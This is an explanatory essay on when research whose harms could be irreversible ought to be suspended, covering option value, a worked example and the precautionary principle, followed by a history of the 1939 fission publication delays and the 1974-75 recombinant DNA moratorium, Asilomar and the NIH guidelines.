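# Criteria for suspending research whose harms would be irreversible

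## What it means to suspend research, and why irreversibility matters

A research moratorium is a suspension of specified scientific work until a date, a review or a stated condition. Moratoria are unusual, since regulators mostly let science proceed under standing rules about consent, containment and waste, and punish breaches afterwards. Scientists and governments have turned to moratoria when they feared that acting afterwards would be too late to undo the harm. The best-known case began in 1974, when American biologists published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Similar disputes have since arisen over research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, heritable changes to human embryos, mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules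 of known life) and the most capable AI systems.

The case for suspending research rests each time on irreversible harm, meaning harm that nobody can realistically undo. This is a narrower criterion than danger. An explosion in a chemistry laboratory can kill people, but the survivors can still close the laboratory, rebuild it and change the rules before anyone repeats the experiment. The damage from some other research would keep spreading after the laboratory had closed. In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open in such cases, which depends heavily on what people will learn in the meantime.

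### Moratoria, funding pauses, publication delays and bans

People use the word "pause" for several arrangements that work quite differently.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium | Researchers or their professional bodies | Those who choose to honour it | The participants agree that the work can resume, or enough of them stop complying |
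| Funding pause | A funder, often a government agency | Recipients of that funder's money | The funder releases the grants, usually under new review rules |
| Publication delay | Authors and editors, sometimes under government pressure | The authors and journals concerned | The paper appears in full, appears with parts missing, or never appears |
| Legal ban | A legislature or regulator | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Repeal, expiry, or a licence for particular work |

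A voluntary moratorium can start within weeks because it needs no statute. It suits a small field whose members know one another and depend on one another's good opinion, since a defector risks only their reputation. A funding pause has more force over a university laboratory that relies on grants, but none over a company spending its own money or a laboratory abroad.

Delaying publication differs from the other measures because it doesn't stop the experiment. By the time an editor holds back a manuscript, the organism is already in a freezer and its makers know how they made it. The delay offers some protection against others copying the work, but none against the stored organism leaking. A legal ban applies most broadly within its territory and is the hardest measure to adjust. It is a moratorium only if the statute includes an expiry date or a review, because otherwise it makes no provision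 for the work to resume.

Much therefore depends on the lifting condition, meaning the finding, rule or date that would end the suspension. A date is easy to check, but it can pass before the original question is answered. Requiring a finding ("until someone shows that the organism cannot survive outside the laboratory") keeps the suspension tied to its purpose, but someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the evidence may never come. Funders and governments often settle for a rule that lets work resume once a system of oversight exists. This can be sensible, but work may then resume without anyone knowing more about the hazard than when it stopped.

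### How a harm becomes irreversible

In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) pointed out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. He distinguished two things people might mean by the word. One is the loss of flexibility, when a step taken today removes choices that somebody will want later. The other is the loss of something unique that has no adequate substitute. Both matter for research, but a suspension mainly protects flexibility, which four mechanisms can destroy.

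Some harms come from things that reproduce, such as an escaped virus or an invasive species. The damage is not proportional to the amount released, and closing the laboratory after the escape does not stop the spread. Mirror life would belong in this category if anyone could build it and it could survive outdoors.

Other harms are inherited. A change to the DNA of an embryo's future eggs or sperm can reach that person's children and grandchildren. It spreads far more slowly than an epidemic and starts with very few carriers. It is irreversible in practice mostly for ethical reasons, since no decent government would stop the carriers from having children.

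Knowledge creates a different problem because people can't unlearn it. Once researchers know that a certain change makes a virus spread between mammals, they can destroy the virus, but they will still know how to make it. Others can learn where to look even from a report that only says such a change is possible. This is the usual worry about dual-use research, which is done for benefit but has results that could also be used to do harm.

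Finally, research can release copies that nobody can recall. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. Even if the developer deletes the original file, the copies remain on other people's machines. This resembles the spread of knowledge, but a downloaded model is ready to run, while a person who reads how to make a pathogen still needs materials and considerable practical skill.

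Irreversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD manual *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that after a primary forest is cleared, a secondary forest can grow that may look much the same but has a different ecology. Likewise, a vaccine might control the spread of an escaped virus, and a published method might go out of date. The question is what it would take to restore an acceptable state, and whether anyone could do so in time.

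How a harm becomes irreversible also affects which kind of suspension could help. Delaying publication is meant to limit the spread of knowledge and does little to contain an organism that reproduces. For heritable changes, a society may be able to permit laboratory study and forbid only the step that creates a pregnancy. Suspending AI training after a model's parameters have been published does not withdraw the published model.

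### Option value

Economists usually judge public projects by cost-benefit analysis, which compares expected values. The analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and recommends the project if the total is higher than the alternative's. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, showed that this procedure goes wrong for irreversible decisions when more information is still to come, because it leaves out the option of waiting. Going ahead now removes that option, so the analysis should count the option's value against the project.

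The OECD manual illustrates the point with a forest that its owner can keep or irreversibly clear for farming. The owner knows what the crops will be worth but not what the standing forest is worth, because it may contain valuable genetic material. If the owner keeps the forest for one period, they then find out. If it proves valuable, keeping it gives a total of 320 over the two periods, while clearing it at that stage would give 140. If not, clearing gives 140 and keeping gives 60. Waiting therefore lets the owner choose the better course in either case. An owner who commits to farming or permanent preservation on the first day loses that choice.

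Option value is what the owner gains by keeping the choice open until more is known. The environmental literature uses the term "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from a different quantity related to people's aversion to risk. The argument uses only expected values, so even someone entirely indifferent to risk should accept it.

Option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, all at once. The OECD manual states that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that, for choices between doing all of something and doing none of it, option value can never exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. A moratorium during which nobody studies the hazard therefore has no option value, however severe and permanent the harm might be, though there may be other reasons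 for it.

Even where option value exists, it is not always large. The manual describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. Such estimates are scarce, and none in the manual concerns a decision to halt a line of research.

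### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory can run a project that yields 100 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is not, in whatever units one likes. The chance that it is safe is 95%. Acting now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 95 − 50 = 45.

The total is positive, so a conventional analysis would favour going ahead.

Now suppose the laboratory pauses first to test whether the project is dangerous. The delay reduces every payoff, good or bad, to 90% of its value. The test detects a dangerous project with probability q and never raises a false alarm. If the test raises an alarm, the laboratory abandons the project and gets nothing. Otherwise it goes ahead.

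If the project is safe (95%), it yields 100 as before. If it is dangerous and the test detects this (5% × q), the loss is avoided. The remaining possibility is that the project is dangerous and the test misses it, which has probability 5% × (1 − q) and costs 1,000. Before the discount for delay, the plan is worth 95 − 50 × (1 − q), or 45 + 50q. Waiting is therefore worth

0.9 × (45 + 50q) = 40.5 + 45q,

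and this beats 45 only if q exceeds 0.1.

| Share of dangers the test detects (q) | Value of waiting | Gain over acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 18 |
| 1 | 85.5 | 40.5 |

A pause that yields no new information loses 4.5, all of it from the delay. A pause to run a test would still break even if the test missed nearly nine dangers in ten, because the loss it occasionally prevents is much bigger than the benefit it postpones.

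The loss is set at 1,000 because the harm cannot be undone. If the laboratory could clean up after a failure, so that the total loss were only 100, acting now would be worth 95 − 5 = 90, while waiting for a perfect test would be worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. The laboratory should then go ahead at once and fix any problems as they appear, even though the chance of failure is still 5%.

If the loss returns to its original size and the chance of harm rises to 15%, acting now is worth 85 − 150 = −65. The laboratory should refuse whether or not anyone will ever learn more, so option value plays no part in that conclusion. With these payoffs, the expected value of acting now is negative whenever the chance of harm is above one in eleven, about 9%. Anyone who puts the risk above that level is arguing against the project itself, and should not be satisfied with a moratorium that lapses on a fixed date.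 Advocates of suspending research often do not make clear whether they are relying on this argument or on option value.

Learning more can still change the decision. At a 15% chance of harm, going ahead after a test raises no alarm is worth −65 + 150q before the discount, where q is the share of dangers the test detects. This is positive only if the test detects more than about 43% of dangers, and that threshold could serve as a condition for lifting the suspension. Since the laboratory remains free to refuse later, a suspension with such a condition is never worth less than a permanent refusal, at least on paper. Similarly, in the OECD's forest example, waiting is better than committing to preserve the forest for ever, provided there is some chance that clearing it will turn out to be better.

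If the chance of harm were only 1%, the test would have to detect about 99% of dangers to justify the delay. If the chance were much lower, even a perfect test would not justify the delay unless the possible loss were larger than 1,000.

### Objections

Suspending research can also cause irreversible harm. If a suspended project would have produced a cure, the patients who die during the suspension are lost as irreversibly as anyone killed by an accident. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, raised this problem for any principle that gives special weight to irreversible harm, since precautions can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD manual describes the same problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, but the warming that occurs while cuts are delayed cannot be reversed either.

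The objection is correct, and the 90% figure in the worked example accounts for it. If a pause cut the value of everything that followed to 60%, the test would have to detect more than 60% of dangers for waiting to be worthwhile. If a pause destroyed more than about 53% of the value, no test could justify it. Deaths caused by delay therefore raise the standard a moratorium has to meet, but the two sides still differ. A late cure still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, and the society that delayed it can change its mind next year. Society no longer has that choice once an escaped organism has established itself. This reply weakens the longer a suspension lasts, because teams disperse and their skills are lost.

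A more awkward objection is that the chance of harm is hard to estimate, because there is no accident record for organisms that nobody has yet made. In the example, the decision depends heavily on whether that chance is 1%, 5% or 15%. An expert who can say only that it lies somewhere between one in a thousand and one in five cannot tell the laboratory whether to go ahead, wait or refuse. The OECD manual answers that waiting may itself produce better estimates, in which case the argument for delay survives. That is correct, but it assumes that somebody can say how much the estimates will improve.

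*A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* reworks the theory without probabilities, for a decision-maker in total uncertainty who follows the maximin rule, which ranks each option by its worst possible outcome. The results resemble the standard ones, with important differences in size. Few people would want to apply so drastic a rule to all of science. In the laboratory example, the worst outcome of going ahead is a loss of 1,000 and the worst outcome of refusing is zero. The laboratory would therefore refuse even if the true chance of harm were one in a million, and only a perfect test could change its decision.

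The theoretical objection comes from Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). He studied a decision-maker who makes a choice, receives some information, and chooses again before learning the whole truth. He asked how the initial choice changes when the decision-maker expects better information. The expected answer, which economists call the irreversibility effect, is that the more one is going to learn, the less one should commit to now. Epstein proved that this holds for an all-or-nothing choice like the laboratory's. It also holds in his model of a planner who builds highways over farmland and cannot turn them back into farms, even though the planner can pave as much or as little as he likes.

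It fails in his model of household saving. Spending is irreversible in the relevant sense because money spent today is gone, and the prospect of better information about investment returns gives the household a reason to save more. But a household that expects to invest wisely later also has less need to save, so it can spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on the household's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses its value as consumption rises. Better information leads to more saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that has to order machinery before it knows what its product will sell for.

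Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, which is closer to the usual subject of precaution. They found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence" is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Prudence here measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes a person save. For the utility functions in Epstein's savings model, the condition is that relative risk aversion is below 1, the same threshold. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, but also finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

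The argument for waiting applies to a decision about whether to perform one particular experiment, which is close to all-or-nothing. Decisions about the size of a programme, such as how many laboratories or how large a budget it should have, may be more like the savings problem. A funder who expects much better vaccines in ten years might reasonably tolerate somewhat more risk today, expecting later accidents to be easier to handle. The prospect of more knowledge is therefore not always a reason to do less research now, and anyone who uses it to argue for a partial cutback has more to prove than someone who uses it to argue for a full stop.

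*Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, by Charlier, raises an objection that bears more directly on research. The standard models assume that information arrives over time, whatever the decision-maker does. Charlier assumed instead that only the irreversible step produces information, and showed that the irreversibility effect can then disappear. His example is genetically modified organisms, which may have to be released before anyone can learn how they behave in the open. Under this assumption, q in the laboratory example is zero for as long as the pause lasts, and pausing is worse than proceeding.

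A badly drawn moratorium can halt the learning that was supposed to justify it, because the missing knowledge often has to come from research. The remedy is to seek that knowledge in ways that are themselves reversible, such as work in high containment, experiments on harmless relatives of a dangerous organism, or computer simulation. The moratorium then has to distinguish this work from the work it stops. That can be hard, partly because some of the permitted work may be precursor research, which is harmless in itself but brings a dangerous result closer.

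### The precautionary principle

Environmental treaties and statutes often deal with these problems through the precautionary principle. In its mild form, the principle is that a lack of full scientific certainty about a serious threat is no reason to postpone measures against it. Hardly anyone disagrees with that, but it settles very little because it leaves open which measures are worth taking. In its strong form, the principle requires whoever wants to act to prove first that the action is safe. Critics answer that the strong form rules out every option, including inaction. A new vaccine may do harm, but so may the lack of one, so a regulator who took the rule literally could neither approve the vaccine trial nor forbid it.

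One response is to confine the principle to a limited class of harms. Sunstein proposed two such versions in his 2006 article. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm and lack information about its size and likelihood should make some sacrifice now to keep the option of preventing it later. This turns the argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry into a legal rule. A moratorium can preserve that option, but society gives up the benefits of the research while it lasts. The conditions of the original argument still apply, so if regulators have no prospect of learning anything, the option will never be useful.

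The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when the possible harm is extremely severe. Part of applying it is calculating the expected loss, which people neglect to do. In the laboratory example, a one in ten thousand chance of losing a million cancels out a benefit of 100, so a committee that treats that probability as zero will get the decision wrong. A supporter might go further and give up more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than their expected loss from fire.

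The most demanding version of the precautionary principle applies a limited form of maximin. The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only when there is good reason to discount estimates of probability, when some alternatives have outcomes that one could hardly accept, and when the person choosing cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees. With those limits, the principle would not block ordinary medical research, where the possible gains matter a great deal. It might block an experiment that addresses a question of modest interest but could do worldwide damage.

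The restricted principle still has two difficulties. First, people can imagine almost any line of research ending in catastrophe, and if that were enough to suspend it, the restricted principle would be as paralysing as the strong one. It needs some threshold of plausibility, such as a mechanism that specialists in the field cannot rule out, and people will disagree about where that threshold lies. Second, suspending research can also risk catastrophe. Scientists who alter dangerous viruses have defended the work as preparation for natural pandemics, and if they are right, stopping it could leave people less prepared for one. A rule for avoiding catastrophe is little help in such cases until somebody compares the two risks, which means going back to rough probabilities.

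### Questions to put to each episode

No formula will settle whether a particular suspension was justified, but the arguments above suggest questions to ask. A sound case for stopping research needs reasonable answers to all of them.

1. How severe could the harm be? A death in a clinical trial is irreversible, but it is a bounded loss of a kind that medicine already has rules for. The stakes are different if the damage could reach people who have nothing to do with the research.

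2. How irreversible is it, and by which mechanism? An organism that reproduces, a change that descendants inherit, a published method and a copied file call for different remedies at different moments, and a suspension that starts after the irreversible step has little left to protect.

3. How likely is it? A rough range may be enough if the whole range points to the same decision. If it does not, the people deciding should admit as much, and should make clear whether they think the work is too risky to do or merely too risky to do yet.

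4. What alternatives exist? Safer experiments might yield most of the same benefit, and better containment might remove most of the risk without a halt. It matters as well who would carry on regardless, since a laboratory outside the suspension may take up the same work with less care.

5. What could a pause teach? Somebody has to be doing the studies, the suspension has to leave those studies free to continue, and the lifting condition has to be something their results could meet.

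## Fission papers and recombinant DNA, 1939 to the 1980s

Physicists argued about withholding dangerous results a generation before biologists suspended any experiments. In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, heard that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. If each split released more neutrons, those could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which a government might use to make a bomb. Szilard proposed a publication delay, as defined above, rather than a moratorium. He wanted the experiments to go ahead, and did some himself, but proposed that physicists in Britain, France and the United States keep the results from Germany.

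Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first dismissed the idea with "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility was remote, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely event, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the event would happen.

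By March 1939 Szilard and Fermi had both found that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had just published the same finding from a similar experiment. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructs what followed. Szilard's friends cabled Paris to ask the French to withhold further results. The next result would be the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington had agreed to cooperate, but Joliot refused. His group disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would honour a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also feared losing credit and funding, and a mistaken American news release had led them to think the secret was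 already out. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium soon afterwards, and the Columbia physicists published their results too.

Withholding fission research became general practice only once the war began. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after September 1939, and the Americans followed in the spring and summer of 1940. Columbia withheld Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. German physicists got that measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. He said he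 expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that physicists would still get credit for their discoveries. Within weeks the committee controlled everything published on fission in the United States, without any government order. Nobody meant the secrecy to slow the American bomb project, though it may have slowed the German one.

### The technique and the experiment that caused alarm

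In the early 1970s biologists worried that an altered organism might escape, a hazard that secrecy would have done little to reduce. Bacteria make restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences. In 1972 researchers found that one of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky ends" that pair with any other ends cut by the same enzyme, so a fragment from a toad can join a fragment from a bacterium. Researchers attach the foreign fragment to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, or to a phage, a virus that infects them. They then put this carrier, called a vector, into *Escherichia coli*, and each cell copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*.

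*E. coli* was cheap, fast-growing and familiar, but it lives in the human intestine. The laboratory strain, K-12, had been in culture since the 1920s, and most biologists believed that it could no longer survive outside the lab. Many of those taking up the new methods had trained as biochemists and had little experience handling germs.

The first alarm came before the discovery about EcoRI. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells. His group also planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. The following account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), who from 1975 ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. In June 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz described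 the project at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that grows in the gut. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed the step involving *E. coli*. In a 2008 essay he wrote that his group had decided to wait until it could be sure there was no risk, a condition that hardly any experiment could meet.

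Some evidence about SV40 already existed, because batches of early polio vaccine given to several million people had accidentally contained the virus. In January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed the data at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They found no sign of change in the rate or type of cancer among the recipients, though they wanted a longer study. Some of them were already worried about the harm that caution might do. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, and that researchers ought to accept some risk.

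Berg's decision to hold back applied only to his own laboratory. When Boyer described the work with EcoRI at a conference in June 1973, somebody remarked that biologists could now join any DNA they liked, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. The Academy put Berg in charge. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids from Stanford were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up.

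### The Berg letter of July 1974

Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974. In July it published a letter with eleven signatures, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment and to think carefully before doing a third.

| Experiment | Request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
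| Type 1: new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes their strain lacks, or new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics | Defer | *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including pathogens, so the new genes could spread widely |
| Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA | Defer | Such molecules might spread more easily to bacteria living in people and animals, and so increase cancer or other diseases |
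| Joining other animal DNA to plasmids or phages | Weigh carefully | Many animal cells contain DNA sequences also found in tumour viruses, so a harmless-looking fragment might carry one |

Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains why the committee treated animal DNA differently. The category covered many experiments, and the members disagreed about how dangerous they were. They also hesitated over a blanket moratorium because nobody had imposed one on a new field before, and the nearest precedent was the physicists' secrecy of 1940.

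The letter called for the deferral to last until either somebody had evaluated the hazards better or there were adequate methods of stopping the molecules from spreading. The second condition mattered a great deal later because biologists could meet it without finding out whether the molecules were dangerous. The signatories set no end date, but they asked for an international meeting early in 1975. They also asked the NIH to form an advisory committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They acknowledged that the risks were potential, not demonstrated, and that the deferral would delay or prevent some worthwhile research.

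The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed, despite many protests. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the listed experiments. One commercial supplier shipped its enzymes with a notice forbidding their use in the deferred work. The field was small, public funders paid for most of it, and everyone knew that a meeting to reconsider the moratorium was only months away. But *Nature* accidentally dropped some words from the letter, making it seem to forbid long-established research on natural plasmids, which infuriated the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson.

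### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, most of them molecular biologists, with 16 journalists and four lawyers. David Baltimore told them at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Working groups on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms offered very different advice. The plasmid group had written a long report that sorted experiments into six classes, the last of them too dangerous to perform for the time being. The virus group advised in two pages that most work could go ahead under existing rules for tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer carriers.

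The participants knew too little to settle these differences. Fredrickson points out that the answers would eventually have to come from the same experiments that looked hazardous. Charlier's model describes this difficulty, in which pausing research also stops the learning.

Two ideas ended the deadlock at the meeting. One was to rank experiments by estimated risk and set precautions for each rank, so participants no longer had to choose between permitting everything and forbidding everything. The other was biological containment, championed by Sydney Brenner of Cambridge. Laboratories already relied on physical barriers such as safety cabinets and air locks, which fail when people are careless. Brenner proposed breeding bacteria, plasmids and phages that could not survive outside the laboratory. A group of phage specialists worked overnight and had drafted a design by morning.

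Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the resulting scheme.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiments | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None required |
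| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms | Also no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing hosts at first, with safer ones as they become available; the safest available for animal DNA |
| Moderate | Joining animal-virus DNA, or random pieces of mammalian DNA, to bacterial carriers | Also gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Hosts and carriers with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
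| High | Work whose product could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Also air locks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and carriers whose growth stays in the laboratory |

Some recombinant DNA experiments stayed suspended, without a full ban on the subject, because no available containment seemed good enough. They included cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

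The scheme kept toxin genes off limits but changed other categories from 1974. Work with tumour-virus DNA, which the Berg letter had asked everyone to defer, became permissible with weakened bacteria. Random fragments of mammalian DNA, which the letter had only asked people to weigh, came under the same restrictions, because the participants thought the DNA of warm-blooded animals was the most likely to contain hidden viruses harmful to humans.

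On the last morning Brenner forced a vote on whether work should proceed with safeguards, and a large majority voted in favor by a show of hands. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, and Cohen, who objected to endorsing wording he had not seen.

The seven-month pause had produced little new knowledge about the hazard. The summary statement called the risks extremely difficult to evaluate and listed basic unanswered questions, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors. Participants had gained a plausible way to meet the Berg letter's second condition, but much of it was still a plan. The specially weakened strains did not yet exist, so experiments that required them had to wait longer. The pause's option value therefore came more from finding a safer method than from learning how dangerous the old one was.

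### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge hearings

The day after the conference, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In mid-1975 the committee circulated a draft of detailed guidelines that many scientists considered laxer than what they had agreed at Asilomar. Forty-eight biologists signed a protest, Berg also objected, and the committee tightened the text in December. The final guidelines, completed in June 1976, graded weakened host organisms into three classes, with criteria for each. Peterson dates the resumption of experiments to that month.

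The NIH had no statutory power to regulate, and its rules bound only its own staff and the institutions it funded. It had too few people to check compliance, so it relied on university committees. It also had an interest in seeing the research succeed. But it knew the science better than any other agency, and researchers trusted it enough to keep waiting. Its reach grew later, when the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the NIH guidelines.

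Fredrickson thought the rules would not last unless the public had some say in them. He revived a dormant advisory committee to review the draft and gave it 20 members, including two college students, two ethicists, a judge and Robert Sinsheimer, a prominent critic of the research. Outsiders could comment, and the NIH answered them in print. From 1979 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee itself had 25 members, a third of whom were not scientists.

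Some cities didn't want to leave the matter to the NIH. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held extensive public hearings, led mainly by a review board of seven citizens, a doctor and the city's health commissioner. In 1977 the city passed an ordinance that allowed the research to continue but required extra containment and health monitoring. Other towns passed similar rules, mostly adding to the federal ones. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied to keep regulation with the NIH.

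### Why the rules loosened

According to Fredrickson, the NIH did not substantively relax the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978. By then it had several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

In 1977 a meeting of specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen by accident or to pass harmful genes to other bacteria under normal conditions. Anderson and a colleague had presented experiments at Asilomar that suggested the same, and the plasmid group's report had included relevant calculations. Fredrickson attributes the delay to the participants having no time to absorb this material. If he is right, a slower conference might have produced milder initial rules.

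After Asilomar, biologists also discovered a fundamental difference between how bacteria and animals turn genes into proteins, which makes a random piece of animal DNA less likely to produce a working toxin or hormone in *E. coli*. Meanwhile, other laboratories had bred the weakened strains that Brenner wanted, and according to Peterson, no escape had been recorded in the work since 1976.

The NIH moved many experiments into lower risk categories. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how, into the early 1980s, the agency also exempted certain kinds from review and gave local institutions more of the administration. In 1987 a National Research Council committee concluded that organisms made with recombinant DNA pose no unique risks. It said regulators should look at an organism's traits and its ability to persist and transfer genes, not at the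 technique that produced it. The NIH guidelines remain the backbone of American biosafety oversight, according to the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026).

### Was the harm absent or prevented?

Nobody has traced an epidemic or a rise in cancer to recombinant DNA. Berg, quoted in Evilutionary Biologist's *Asilomar '75* (2008), pointed to 33 years of experiments by researchers around the world. That record would look the same whether the danger was imaginary or the precautions contained it.

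The loosening of containment offers a rough test of whether strict containment had been preventing a common kind of accident. After 1978, laboratories moved the same experiments to ordinary benches and many more people took them up, but accidents did not multiply. Together with the findings on K-12, this is good evidence that routine cloning of harmless genes in that strain was never very dangerous. The people who received contaminated polio vaccine provide some independent evidence about SV40, since they were exposed to the live virus and not just a few of its genes in a bacterium.

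This test has limits because most of the later record concerns bacteria that would have survived poorly outside the laboratory anyway. The NIH relaxed the physical precautions much more than the biological ones, and Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, published by a biotechnology company, notes that molecular biologists still use weakened forms of *E. coli*, partly because of Asilomar. The record also provides little evidence about the experiments that the conference kept suspended. Cloning a toxin gene in a hardy gut bacterium might have been as dangerous as people feared, in which case the restrictions prevented harm.

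A clean record is also weaker evidence about rare disasters than about common accidents. If a million independent experiments of one kind cause no harm, the usual statistical bound (at 95% confidence) puts the chance of harm at no more than about three in a million per experiment. That is reassuring if the worst case is a sick technician, but if the worst case is a pandemic, the bound still allows for about three in the next million experiments, so evidence of safety has to come from understanding the organism instead. Slow harms are even harder to rule out, because a slight rise in cancer decades later would be difficult to connect with any laboratory. The Asilomar statement called for research to monitor the escape of altered organisms for this sort of reason.

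Watson came to regret supporting the moratorium, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes his later campaign against regulating the research. His case looks stronger in hindsight than it was in 1974, when the signatories did not know what the Falmouth meeting would conclude. They faced a possible harm that could reproduce itself, and they asked for a delay of months. The rules that followed are easier to criticise, since laboratories worked for years under restrictions that the evidence might have allowed the NIH to lift sooner.

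### A model to copy?

Scientists have often cited Asilomar as a model for handling a risky new technology. *Pathogen Security* gives the usual reasons: researchers acted early, wrote guidelines that could change with the evidence, and so avoided restrictive legislation. Critics object to what the organisers left out. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, argues that the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary controls. To do that, she says, Berg and his colleagues had to exclude the most basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

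The defence is that a wider agenda would have produced no agreement. Peterson's account makes this believable. The participants were still arguing over risk categories at lunchtime on the last day, and a debate about altering human beings would have divided them much more deeply. Some researchers wanted the work to wait until society had settled those issues. The leading scientists urged them to take their concerns elsewhere because they feared that a deadlock would leave the decision to a frightened Congress.

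This defence works better for some omissions than for others. The molecular biologists at the conference had no particular authority over weapons, and a treaty already existed. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference. Relying on the treaty turned out to be a mistake, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it, but a containment scheme for university laboratories would not have stopped that programme either. The omission caused trouble later, because American biosafety rules grew out of a discussion of accidents, and policy on deliberate misuse took decades to follow.

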